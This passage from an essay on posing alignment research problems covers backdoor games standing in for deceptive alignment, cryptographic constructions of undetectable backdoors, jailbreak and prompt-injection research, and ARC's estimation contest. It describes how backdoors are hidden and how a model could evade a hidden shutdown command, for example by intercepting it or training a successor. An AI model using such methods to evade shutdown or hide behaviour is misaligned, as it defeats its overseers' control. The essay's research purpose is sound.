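3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*. The defender has to say which.

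The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from D. F is defendable if some method wins with probability close to 1 against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

The trigger must be chosen at random, even if that seems generous to the defender, because the game is hopeless otherwise. Let F contain the functions that output 1 on exactly one input, and let D be uniform. Suppose the attacker could see x* before choosing f. It could then choose the f that outputs 1 at x* and an f* that outputs 1 at some other random point. These functions differ on only two of the 2^n inputs. Whichever pair the defender receives, it sees a function that outputs 1 at a random point, together with an unrelated random input, so no method does better than random guessing. In effect, the attacker has removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one to f*. An attacker who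 could choose the trigger could do the same by choosing it at random.

Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose f before learning x*, so the special point of f is almost certainly not x*. The only f* that differs from f at x* is then the function that outputs 1 there. A defender that rejects whenever the output is 1 will be wrong in about one in 2^n games.

### What the defender's computing power changes

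If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension of F, a standard measure of how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The class in the example has d = 1, since none of its functions outputs 1 on two inputs. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender using the best strategy loses with probability proportional to dε, up to a maximum of one half.

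If ε is as large as 1/d, the attacker can make D uniform over those d inputs, give f random outputs on them, and flip the output at x* to get f*. The outputs of f* are then just as random and contain no information about x*.

When ε is much smaller, the defender can relearn the function. It draws about 1/(5ε) inputs, labels them with the function it received, and runs a learning algorithm that uses only those labels to predict the output at the suspect input. With probability at least 4/5, the sample contains no input where f and f* differ, so the labels match f even if the defender received f*. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects if most predictions disagree with the received function's output at the suspect input. With enough repetitions, it loses with probability at most about 15dε, which is 0.15 per cent if d = 100 and ε is one in a million.

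That learning algorithm takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a polynomial-time defender can use the same method whenever F is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can probably find an approximately correct function from random labelled examples.

Now let F contain all circuits up to some polynomial size, and let ε be 2^−n. The VC dimension of F is polynomial in n, so a defender with unlimited time almost always wins. But a polynomial-time defender can't do noticeably better than guessing if two cryptographic assumptions hold. The first is that one-way functions exist. The second is that circuits can be scrambled efficiently so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two circuits with identical behaviour was scrambled.

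The attacker's f is a scrambled circuit for a function that looks random to anyone without its secret key. Once the attacker sees x*, it makes a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at x*, and writes the wrong output for x* directly into the circuit. With the right output written in, the circuit would compute the same function as f, and the scrambling would hide the change. The wrong output is just as well hidden, because someone with only the punctured key cannot distinguish the right bit at x* from a coin flip.

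The game can also be too easy for the defender. In a class of 2^n random functions, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no legal f* to choose. Christiano and colleagues used such a class to show that a class can be defendable without being learnable, but found the example unsatisfying for this reason. They fixed it by adding versions of each function with one output altered. The attacker then always has a legal move, and the defender wins by checking whether the suspect input is the one whose output was altered.

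Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose D is uniform, and the trigger x* reaches a leaf at depth k in f and depth k* in f*. Every input that agrees with x* on the bits read along both paths gets the same answers as x* from f and f*, so the two trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(k + k*) of inputs. If ε is 2^−60, then k + k* must be at least 60, so one of the leaves must be at depth 30 or more. The attacker chose f before x* was drawn at random, and in a tree with 1,000 leaves a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most 1,000/2^30, about one in a million. The deep leaf is therefore almost certainly in f*, so the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches.

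### How the game differs from deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate only when it detects signs that it is in training. In the analogy, f is a fully cooperative model, f* is the deceptive one, and the trigger x* is an input on which f* does not cooperate. Detecting the trigger at runtime is a reasonable goal, since developers can run a monitor alongside the model.

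The analogy fails at the random trigger, as the paper acknowledges. The inputs on which a deceptive model misbehaves would depend on its architecture and training data, not on a random draw. So the rule that makes the game winnable has no counterpart in deceptive alignment. Relearning is also a doubtful defence, because a similar learning process is supposed to have produced the deception.

The paper presents "mechanistic" defences, which examine how the function arrives at its output, as more promising. The depth check is one of the few examples so far. The obvious generalization is to look for logic gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs, but this fails on a backdoored formula found by Thomas Read, in which every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time. The paper leaves open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable.

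In another respect, the game is too hard on the defender. Developers have the training data and can record the whole training process, while the defender sees only the finished function. In the attack on circuits, a defender with the original key could easily spot the trigger by computing the correct output. Christiano and colleagues would like versions of the game that give the defender this kind of information.

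### Small changes to images

The best-known adversary in machine learning can make only small changes to an image. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a leading image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers turned this into a game. The attacker receives a random image x with correct label y, adds a change δ whose size ‖δ‖ₚ is at most ε, and wins if the classifier no longer outputs y. The subscript p specifies how size is measured. For p = ∞, size is the largest change to any one pixel, and a common limit is 8 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. For p = 0, size is the number of pixels changed.

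These rules are exact, and Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that used them. But computing a classifier's true robustness is NP-hard, so researchers usually tried a particular attack and reported how often it failed. This overstates robustness if a better attack exists, and later work showed that 18 proposed defences were weaker than reported.

Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, so Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who would have to make unnoticeable changes, but found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, since the viewers don't mind. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. The most common example in the literature was a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead. The size limit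 is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to see but usually counts as a large change.

An attacker can even win without altering an image. If a classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of ordinary images, the attacker will succeed after about 20 tries. Many of the defences raised this error rate and so made the attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within the rules. When they altered only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, its accuracy fell to zero. Drawing lines across the digits at random angles typically produced an error within six tries.

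Ian Goodfellow, who helped to introduce these rules, was also one of Gilmer's co-authors. He and his colleagues had intended a toy problem with answers that are easy to check, because an image very close to a picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. They hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems, but the best ones mostly optimized the chosen measure directly and did not. Goodfellow still considered the problem useful for basic research on neural networks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives another reason to study it, which is to measure how far machines differ from people. A classifier can be more accurate than people on ordinary images and no better than random guessing on altered ones.

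In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) defend the toy problem, arguing that solving it is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. It remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they see little hope for broader problems if researchers cannot make progress on narrow ones. This is compatible with most of what Gilmer and colleagues say. Robustness to small changes is little evidence of robustness to an attacker who can make large ones, but until researchers achieve it, the larger problem is unsolved too.

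### Language models have blurrier rules

Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models no longer defines its problems even this precisely. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, but such judges make mistakes and can be attacked too.

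Limiting the attacker is also hard. A small change to a picture of a cat matters because the right answer is still "cat". A language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the input, so there is no natural starting point for measuring a change. If every input is allowed, asking the model to repeat a harmful passage counts as an attack, though it reveals nothing new. A model that refuses every request is trivially safe. Some researchers also let the attacker retrain the model, which would be pointless in image classification because the attacker could train the classifier to be wrong.

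A well-posed problem needs limits on the attacker as well as a definite goal. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Success can be defined precisely, for example as the agent sending a particular email, but the attacker can still write anything, over many turns. With "unlearning", the goal itself has become less definite. The term once meant producing a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a given data point, and exact solutions to that problem exist. Researchers now want models to forget whole subjects, such as bioweapons, while remaining good at biology, and there is no equally clear test for that.

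Rando and colleagues also report the opposing view, that the field has moved from toy problems to real security problems. They accept that showing an attack on a vaguely defined target is worthwhile if the harm is obvious. For scientific understanding, they recommend studying precisely defined sub-problems. Researchers could, for example, limit jailbreaks to a fixed-length prefix, but have mostly chosen not to.

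### Backdoors nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company might plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval. The paper compares an honest training procedure, which produces only a model, with a dishonest one, which also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can change the model's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish the two procedures' models. In the black-box version the detector can only query the model, while in the white-box version it sees all the weights.

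The black-box version can use a digital signature scheme. The backdoored model treats part of every input as a message and another part as a signature, and changes its answer if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input on which the two models differ. For the white-box version, Goldwasser and colleagues tamper only with the random numbers used in training. A client could check the data and every training step and still receive a backdoored model.

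Aaronson reported in 2025 that Sam Gunn, Miranda Christ and Neekon Vafa had found technical issues with the paper. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe a problem they credit to Christ and Gunn. In one of the white-box constructions, someone without the key can efficiently do better than the person who has it. The definition required the backdoor to work and be hidden, but did not require the key to give its owner an advantage.

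Bogdanov and colleagues add that requirement. Their backdoor lets its owner find, for any input, a different input with almost the same output. Its strength is the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest difference the owner ever gets. The backdoor gives its owner an advantage only if this ratio is above 1.

The first layer of their network multiplies n input numbers by an m-row table of random numbers, where m is much smaller than n. The trainer secretly picks a list z of n numbers, each 1 or −1, and chooses the rows so that multiplying them by z gives almost zero. Adding z to any input then barely changes the output. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the strength is about 10²⁷ divided by a factor for how much the later layers distort distances. No test can tell the tampered network from an honest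 one with an advantage above roughly 10 percentage points.

This theorem has two adversaries with different powers. The detector can have unlimited time, because honest tables also have lists like z, so finding one doesn't show that a table is dishonest. The outsider who wants to use such a list must be limited to polynomial time, or it could find one by trying every possibility.

All these definitions need an honest model for comparison. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box constructions of 2022 apply only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. No one can write down the distribution of a pre-trained model's weights.

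### Backdoors nobody can remove

Aaronson would like to use backdoors for safety. Developers could hide a shutdown command in a model's weights so well that the model itself could not find it. But an undetectable backdoor can still be removable. Without finding the command, the model could run inside a program that intercepts anything resembling it, or train a second AI with the same goals and no backdoor. Aaronson asks how one could even define an unremovable backdoor, or one that a model can remove only by giving up more of its capabilities than it is willing to.

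Existing definitions avoid this difficulty by limiting what the remover can do. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) uses backdoors as watermarks that identify a model's owner, and requires them to be hard to remove. The definition has to exclude submitting a useless model and training a new one from scratch, since either would trivially succeed. Excluding retraining makes sense if the remover stole the model to avoid the cost of training, but it also excludes Aaronson's second AI.

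Goldwasser and colleagues consider a client who continues to train the model by gradient descent. They show how to rewrite any network so that its outputs stay the same and gradient descent never changes its weights. This result does not cover a client who edits the weights directly. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) allows direct edits, but its proof covers only changes to the last layer's biases.

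However, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the correct answers have enough mathematical structure. Their methods require only queries to the model.

A general definition would have to list the actions the remover can take and the resources each one requires. No one has proposed a list that others accept for an AI with the resources to train its own successor.

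### Whether to assume an adversary at all

A theorist can assume the worst about a system even when nobody is attacking it. Christiano gave one reason to do so in *My research methodology* (2021). Most techniques for preventing an AI from deliberately deceiving people depend on facts about what neural networks learn and how they generalize. He thinks it should be possible to prevent deliberate deception whatever those facts turn out to be, so he looks for methods that would work in every plausible case.

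Later that year the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris warned in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people often confuse several distinct reasons for making worst-case assumptions. One reason is that some systems, such as spam filters, have real opponents who look for their weaknesses. Christiano's reason is ignorance, and better experiments could make it less pressing. A reply to Shlegeris's post adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than realistic cases. This is a good reason for a theorist to start there, but not evidence that the worst case will happen.

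Worst-case assumptions also have drawbacks. They can make a problem impossible to solve, as with the polynomial-time defender of circuits, and they can lead to worse systems. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of three image classifiers, one undefended and two trained to resist small changes. One defended model was a better choice than the undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. The other was never the best choice, although it resisted attacks better than the undefended model.

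In an October 2025 talk, written up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, UK AISI chief scientist Geoffrey Irving described the choice as one between two possible worlds. In "Adversaria", training produces capable systems that find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they meant. A solution has to work in the worst case, and a partial solution is dangerous because it creates false confidence. In "Basinland", alignment is difficult but nothing is working against it. If a system starts close enough to good behaviour, further training and help from other AIs can finish aligning it. Some errors are tolerable, and partial solutions can add up.

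Irving does not know which world we are in, and thinks it may depend on how people train and deploy AI. Even if we were in Basinland, we might not know it. He therefore favours methods that would be useful in both worlds, such as interpretability, which could support worst-case defences and help identify good starting points.

Adversaria is useful to theorists because its problems can take the form of a game, with moves, powers and a winner. To state a Basinland problem, a theorist would need to specify a training process, a set of starting points and a set of acceptable final models. The task would then be to determine which starting points lead to acceptable models. The set of acceptable models is the hardest part to write down. The backdoor game avoids this difficulty by using the attacker's original function f as the standard of good behaviour, but a developer who trains a new model has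 no such f for comparison.

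## Choosing the size and kind of instances

A safety team has to judge one particular network, with a fixed number of weights from one training run. Theorists usually prove things about families of networks, so whoever writes the problem has to choose how large the networks are, where they come from and how much computation a solver may use. These choices can affect which methods do best. In a contest that ARC ran in 2026, changing the shape of the networks reversed the ranking of two families of methods.

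### Unlimited computation

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that worked on alignment theory long before today's language models, often began by ignoring limits on computing power. Its researchers called this unbounded analysis and illustrated it with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no pure machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had time to search every line of play. Nobody could run it, and a computer didn't beat the world champion until 1997, but people now knew what they were trying to approximate. MIRI thought alignment was still where chess had been before Shannon, because nobody could describe an aligned AI even for a computer with unlimited power.

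Ignoring limits on computation makes exact statements possible. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, for example, is a precise definition of an ideal agent. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Because the definition is exact, people can find faults in it. One fault is that it places AIXI outside the world it acts on, so the agent cannot represent the possibility of damaging its own hardware.

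Some problems exist only because computation is limited. The backdoor game for circuits, for example, is hard only for a defender with limited time. Similarly, estimating a network's average output is trivial if the solver can run the network on as many inputs as they like.

### Asymptotic and concrete size

Once computation is limited, a problem can concern what happens as instances grow or what happens at one size. Cryptographers have worked with both. In the asymptotic definition, a scheme is secure if the success rate of every polynomial-time attacker shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the key length n grows. This lets theorists ignore details such as how to count steps, but it doesn't guarantee security at any particular key length. For example, the definition allows an attack that takes 2^(n/10) steps, even though that attack breaks a 100-bit key in about a thousand steps. It rules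 out an attack that takes n¹⁰ steps, which would need 10²⁰ steps to break the same key. The first attack stays faster until keys are almost 1,000 bits long.

In the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others developed "concrete security", in which a theorem gives explicit bounds on time and probability. These bounds can expose proofs that mean little in practice. Suppose a proof turns any forger who succeeds with probability ε after seeing q signatures into a program that factors large numbers with probability ε/q. Dividing by q doesn't matter asymptotically, because q is polynomial. But if q is a billion and ε is one in a thousand, the program succeeds once in a trillion attempts. Such a low success rate may not contradict anything people believe about factoring, so the proof gives little assurance at that size.

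A single fixed instance cannot be hard in the sense theorists usually mean, because some fast program just prints its answer, even if nobody knows which program that is. A contest can avoid this problem by fixing the size of the instances and drawing new ones after entries close.

### Random networks as a base case

Theorists also have to choose where the instances come from. A worst-case guarantee, like the one in ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, would have to cover every setting of the weights. Random networks are easier to analyse because their weights come from an explicit distribution, but they do nothing useful or dangerous. Nobody can write down such a distribution for the trained networks people worry about.

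ARC hopes to get from random networks to trained ones by something like a proof by induction, as Jacob Hilton of ARC explains in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026). Random networks are the base case because every network starts training with random weights. The inductive step would adapt a method that works before a training update to the network after the update. Hilton expects this step to be much harder.

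In a possible plan that Winer sketches, ARC would watch for structure as it enters the model during training and turn that structure into advice for an estimator. The estimator would calculate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophic failure, and developers would train the model to lower it, without needing to see the model fail even once. The estimator would have access to the training history, which the defender in the backdoor game did not have.

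ARC has tried other base cases. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) studies random versions of problems such as counting the solutions of a logical formula and computing permanents. None of these problems has learned or worst-case parameters, so an advice string has no learned structure to describe.

### Reading an average off the weights

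The base case is to estimate a network's average output. This covers the probability of a catastrophe, because if a second program labels each output 1 when it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise, the average label is that probability. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) starts from a scheme that uses such labels, searches for inputs that raise their average, and trains the model to lower it.

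Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, state the problem exactly. The network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the plain layered kind that Dunbar and Aaronson studied. It has L hidden layers of n neurons each, n × n tables of weights and usually ReLU as its activation function. The weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the input X consists of n independent standard Gaussian numbers. Given the weights θ, an algorithm has to estimate

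E[M_θ(X)],

the average output of the network M_θ over random inputs, for every output neuron. The success criterion is the squared error, averaged over random networks.

The algorithm is given the weights of one particular network and has to find that network's average output over inputs. Averaging over the weights as well would make the problem trivial, because the last weight matrix is as likely to be W as −W, so the answer would be zero.

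The obvious method is sampling, which runs the network on N random inputs and averages the results. Its expected squared error is the variance of a single run's output divided by N, and each run takes about 2n²L additions and multiplications. A "mechanistic" method instead estimates the average from the weights, without running the network. Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation, which works through the network layer by layer.

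The weighted sum at each first-layer neuron is exactly Gaussian with mean zero. Its standard deviation σ, the square root of the sum of the neuron's squared weights, is close to 1.41. The average of ReLU over such a Gaussian is σ/√(2π), or about 0.56. One can therefore compute the first layer's averages directly from the weights.

From the second layer on, the sums are not exactly Gaussian, because their inputs have passed through ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. But each sum adds up n nearly independent contributions, so it is close to Gaussian when n is large. Cumulants describe how close, since a Gaussian's cumulants are all zero beyond the second order. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure how lopsided the distribution is.

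The algorithm carries estimates of all cumulants up to some order K through the network. It can calculate exactly how multiplying by a weight matrix changes them. The error comes from the activation function, because the exact rule there is an infinite series and the algorithm keeps only the first few terms.

Dropping the later terms is safe for pairs of different neurons, because their covariance is typically of order 1/√n and later terms contain higher powers of it. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore treat cases where a neuron is repeated separately. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error stopped falling with width, as their analysis predicted.

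### Why width helps and depth hurts

Wu and colleagues prove that, for any fixed depth, the best version of their method reaches a squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², where n is the network's width. Sampling needs time of order n²/ε² to reach the same error, so the advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof assumes that ε is at most of order 1/n and that the activation function is a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, though the team believes it could remove the polynomial restriction.

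Hilton notes that this theorem guarantees nothing at any particular width, so the team also tested the method on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide. With two hidden layers, its error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. With four layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight layers, the version with K = 4 did worse than sampling.

Estimates get less accurate with depth because every layer adds an error that carries into later layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, as a fraction of the variance of a single run, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. The constant depends on K, so tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse if the network is narrow. It also means computing many more numbers. The third-order cumulants of 256 neurons form a table of 17 million entries, and the fourth-order ones a table of 4.3 billion.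 A more compact representation reduces this by a factor of n.

Cumulant propagation is especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the final activation with one that outputs 1 if the sum is above 3 and 0 otherwise. When the probability of a 1 is below one in 5,695, sampling with 5,695 runs is worse than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation used about the same amount of computation and had a relative error below 30 per cent on probabilities 100 times smaller.

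The base case is still incomplete because nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit, or at a fixed width as the permitted error goes to zero.

### A contest at three sizes

In May 2026, ARC worked with the competition platform AIcrowd to turn the problem into a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

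Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average output of every neuron. The ranking depends on the mean squared error in the last layer, which AIcrowd measures against a very large sampling run. According to AIcrowd's *scoring model*, the score is this error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget the program used, with a minimum of 0.1 for that fraction. Lower scores are better. If a program exceeds the budget on a network, its predictions for that network become zeros. The final ranking comes from a private re-run on new networks, so memorizing answers to the public ones does not help.

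The organisers changed the shape of the networks twice. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) presented the first change, a fourfold increase in depth, as a way to make the problem harder.

| Round | Width × depth | Weights | Budget (operations) | Depth ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 × 8 | 0.5 million | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 × 32 | 2.1 million | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 1/8 |
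| Phase 2 | 1,024 × 16 | 16.8 million | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1/64 |

Every round's budget allowed about 65,000 runs of the network, so the relative error of plain sampling stayed the same. A sampler gains nothing by using fewer runs, at least down to a tenth of the budget, because halving the runs doubles the error and halves the multiplier. Cumulant propagation is much more sensitive to the network's shape. For K = 3, its conjectured bound rises by a factor of 64 from the warm-up to Phase 1, then falls by a factor of 512 in Phase 2.

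A contestant measured the effect directly with a different sampling-free method. The forum post *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE* compares the method's median error with that of a matched sampling run for networks of many shapes. The method's error was 0.11 times that of sampling at the warm-up shape, 1.04 times at the Phase 1 shape and 0.12 times at the Phase 2 shape. By this measure, Phase 1 happened to use networks on which the two approaches were about equally accurate.

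### Sampling wins Phase 1

Contestants worked much harder on sampling than Wu and colleagues had for their baseline. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling the input doubles the output, so one can deal with the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048, which consists of both directions along each axis in 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes. Any two axes from different sets meet at the same angle, about 86 degrees, so the directions cover the sphere very evenly.

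Team Puffi combined such a set with a correction from a mechanistic estimate of the early layers. The team's write-up, *The ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, reports a public score of about 91 billionths for its best entry. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the contestants' write-ups, gives a score of 1,653 billionths, about 18 times worse, for the team's cumulant-based estimator. A language model helped compile the survey, but the survey's figure for Team Puffi's best entry matches the team's own.

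Other write-ups describe the same pattern. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* comes from a team whose sampler scored 23 times better than the analytic estimator it started with. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator* reports an error of 2,450 billionths for a method that tracks means and covariances, even after a correction cut that error to about a third. The error for plain sampling was roughly 650 billionths.

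These comparisons cover only published methods. Many teams near the top published nothing, and the organisers' final rescore removed two entries whose scores no published technique could explain. But AIcrowd, which had the code, also said that the best Phase 1 methods tended to be variations on sampling.

The first version of *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method over a simpler one fell from a factor of 46 at depth 4 to 1.3 at depth 32. According to one contestant, this happened because later layers neither damp nor amplify errors in the means, so the errors accumulate over all 32 layers. An experiment by another contestant, trim_qewas, supports this explanation. According to jamesrahenry, a method that tracks only means and covariances would have scored 55 billionths if it had received the true values at every layer, which is better than Team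 Puffi's best entry. So the means and covariances contain enough information for a good estimate, but nobody knew how to calculate them accurately enough at that depth.

The contest also produced theorems about sampling. jamesrahenry describes a proof by the contestant kaileh57 that no fixed set of at most 66,048 directions, with non-negative weights, can beat the evenly spread set by more than about 0.02 per cent. The proof applies to an idealized model of very wide networks with 32 layers. A much better sampler will therefore have to adapt its directions to the particular network or use some negative weights.

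### Phase 2 changes the shape

ARC and AIcrowd changed the networks again. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the new networks were wider and shallower "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive", though still deep enough to be a challenge.

The change had the intended effect. On 10 September the one-person team 504aldo published *Everything we tried*, which describes a cumulant-based entry that scored 5.4 billionths and ranked tenth of 139. Pure sampling scored about 1,200 billionths at this shape. Even if better-placed directions and other tricks improved sampling sevenfold, as they had in Phase 1, its score would still be about 30 times worse than that entry's.

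| Method | Phase 1 score (billionths) | Phase 2 score (billionths) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | about 650 | about 1,200 |
| Best sampling-based entry described above | 91 | no figure |
| Means and covariances only | 2,450 (corrected) | 393 (ARC's example) |
| Higher-order cumulants | 1,653 (Team Puffi) | 5.4 (504aldo) |

All of these are public scores, not results of the private re-run.

In 504aldo's account of working at a fixed size, constant factors that the asymptotic analysis ignores determined whether the method could run at all. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, and so would have scored as if it had predicted zero everywhere. 504aldo first rearranged the calculation to fit the budget. The entry's accuracy then improved in two further steps, and all the later gains came from doing the same calculation with less computation.

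One of those savings was Strassen's method, which multiplies large matrices in fewer operations than the standard method. Wu and colleagues had excluded it from their analysis for simplicity. Another contestant copied 504aldo's program, changed one number that controls how far the program applies Strassen's method, and improved the score by about 3.5 per cent. The change gained the contestant 14 places on the leaderboard, though it revealed nothing about neural networks.

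Fourth-order cumulants took too much computation to track, but 504aldo found that the relevant part of them was almost proportional to the covariances, with a single constant for each layer. Using this pattern roughly halved the error with no extra computation. 504aldo does not know why the pattern holds. A second contestant tested a similar relation in another program and found that it failed in the deeper layers, but the two had measured different quantities. A theorist could study the pattern as an exact question about random networks.

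ARC anticipated that the best score and the best idea might not come from the same entry. Of the $150,000 in main prizes, $120,000 depends only on scores. ARC awards the other $30,000 ($10,000 for Phase 1 and $20,000 for Phase 2) at its discretion to the method that most improves its understanding. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) favour new mechanistic ideas over heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and indecipherable code written by language models. A clever sampling method can still win if it relies on an interesting fact about the networks' structure.

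Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and contestants expected to learn the winners on 15 November. No final results from either phase appear to have been publicly announced by early December.

ARC's broader conjecture, the matching sampling principle, implies that mechanistic methods can do at least as well as sampling on networks of any shape. Phase 2 is weak evidence for that, because ARC chose the shape knowing which methods it would favour. Phase 1 is some evidence against it, but it tested only the methods people had found by July. Phase 2 also supports a narrower claim, that cumulant propagation beats sampling when networks are wide enough for their depth. Wu and colleagues proved a version of this claim.

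Wide networks also matter because GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, is much wider than it is deep. It has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its depth divided by its width is 1/128, which is closer to the ratio in Phase 2 than to the one in Phase 1. The comparison is only about shape, since GPT-3 is not a plain MLP and its weights are not random.

### 432 weights

ARC's smallest trained models show how much difference training makes. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into trying to understand another with 432 weights and did not succeed.

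The 432-weight model reads ten numbers one at a time and updates 16 neurons after each. It has 16 weights for reading a number, 256 for updating the neurons and 160 for producing the answer. ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of the model's accuracy as an explanation. A crude estimate is easy to make, since the model chooses among ten positions and one might guess an accuracy of 10 per cent before looking at the weights. The challenge is to estimate the accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Hilton writes that even this would be a major research breakthrough for most of the larger AlgZoo models, including this one.

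Contestants beat sampling by a factor of 200 on networks with 16.8 million random weights, while ARC could not match sampling on a network with 432 trained weights. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. In a random network, extra width makes the problem easier because the irregularities of individual neurons average out. Training selects weights that work together, so the usual reasons for treating neurons as nearly independent no longer apply.

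The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the 432-weight model is also very narrow. With ten steps and 16 neurons, it resembles a network with a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.6, far outside the range where cumulant propagation works well even on random weights. Testing a wide trained network would separate the effect of training from the effect of narrowness. Neyman and colleagues report some progress on trained two-layer MLPs, which are closer to such a test.

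AlgZoo would also pose a more basic difficulty for a theorist, because one can define ever larger models of the same type but can only find their trained weights by training them. A statement about what happens as the models grow would need a mathematical model of training, which is one of the things the inductive step would have to supply.

### What success would show about a frontier model

We would learn almost nothing directly about frontier models from a better score in the contest or a theorem that covered every depth and width, because no frontier model has random weights. Either result would improve the starting point of ARC's induction, but it could still be useless for safety if nobody finds the inductive step.

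ARC has made one small attempt to go further. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network 8 neurons wide to imitate a random network 16 neurons wide. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The team suggests that this may be because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights, and the smaller network's weights stop being random as it learns. They propose splitting the weights into a structured part, which training has selected, and a random remainder, but nobody has yet shown how to do this in general.

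Success on the 432-weight model would be more informative than another large gain on random networks, because it would show that someone had turned learned structure into an estimate at least once. Hilton argues that before people can fully understand models with billions of weights, they probably have to reach the point where models with a few hundred are easy. He thinks researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding small models compared with partly understanding very large ones. But one success on a small model could depend on peculiarities of its task, and a method that takes months of human effort for each model would not scale.

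At the other end, Hilton thinks that good mechanistic estimates for frontier models should make it possible to catch deceptive alignment during training, even if the model behaves well on every training input. Sampling cannot do this if the model misbehaves only in situations that testers never produce. But estimating an average requires a description of the inputs to average over. Contestants had a formula for their inputs, while developers have only examples of what people and other programs send to a language model. Wu and colleagues list describing these inputs as an open problem, separate from the difficulty of trained weights.

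## Deciding what counts as a solution

ARC could rank the entries in its White-Box Estimation Challenge by computing a score for each. In a contest on a different problem four years earlier, its staff had to judge the quality of each entry themselves.

### A diamond in a vault

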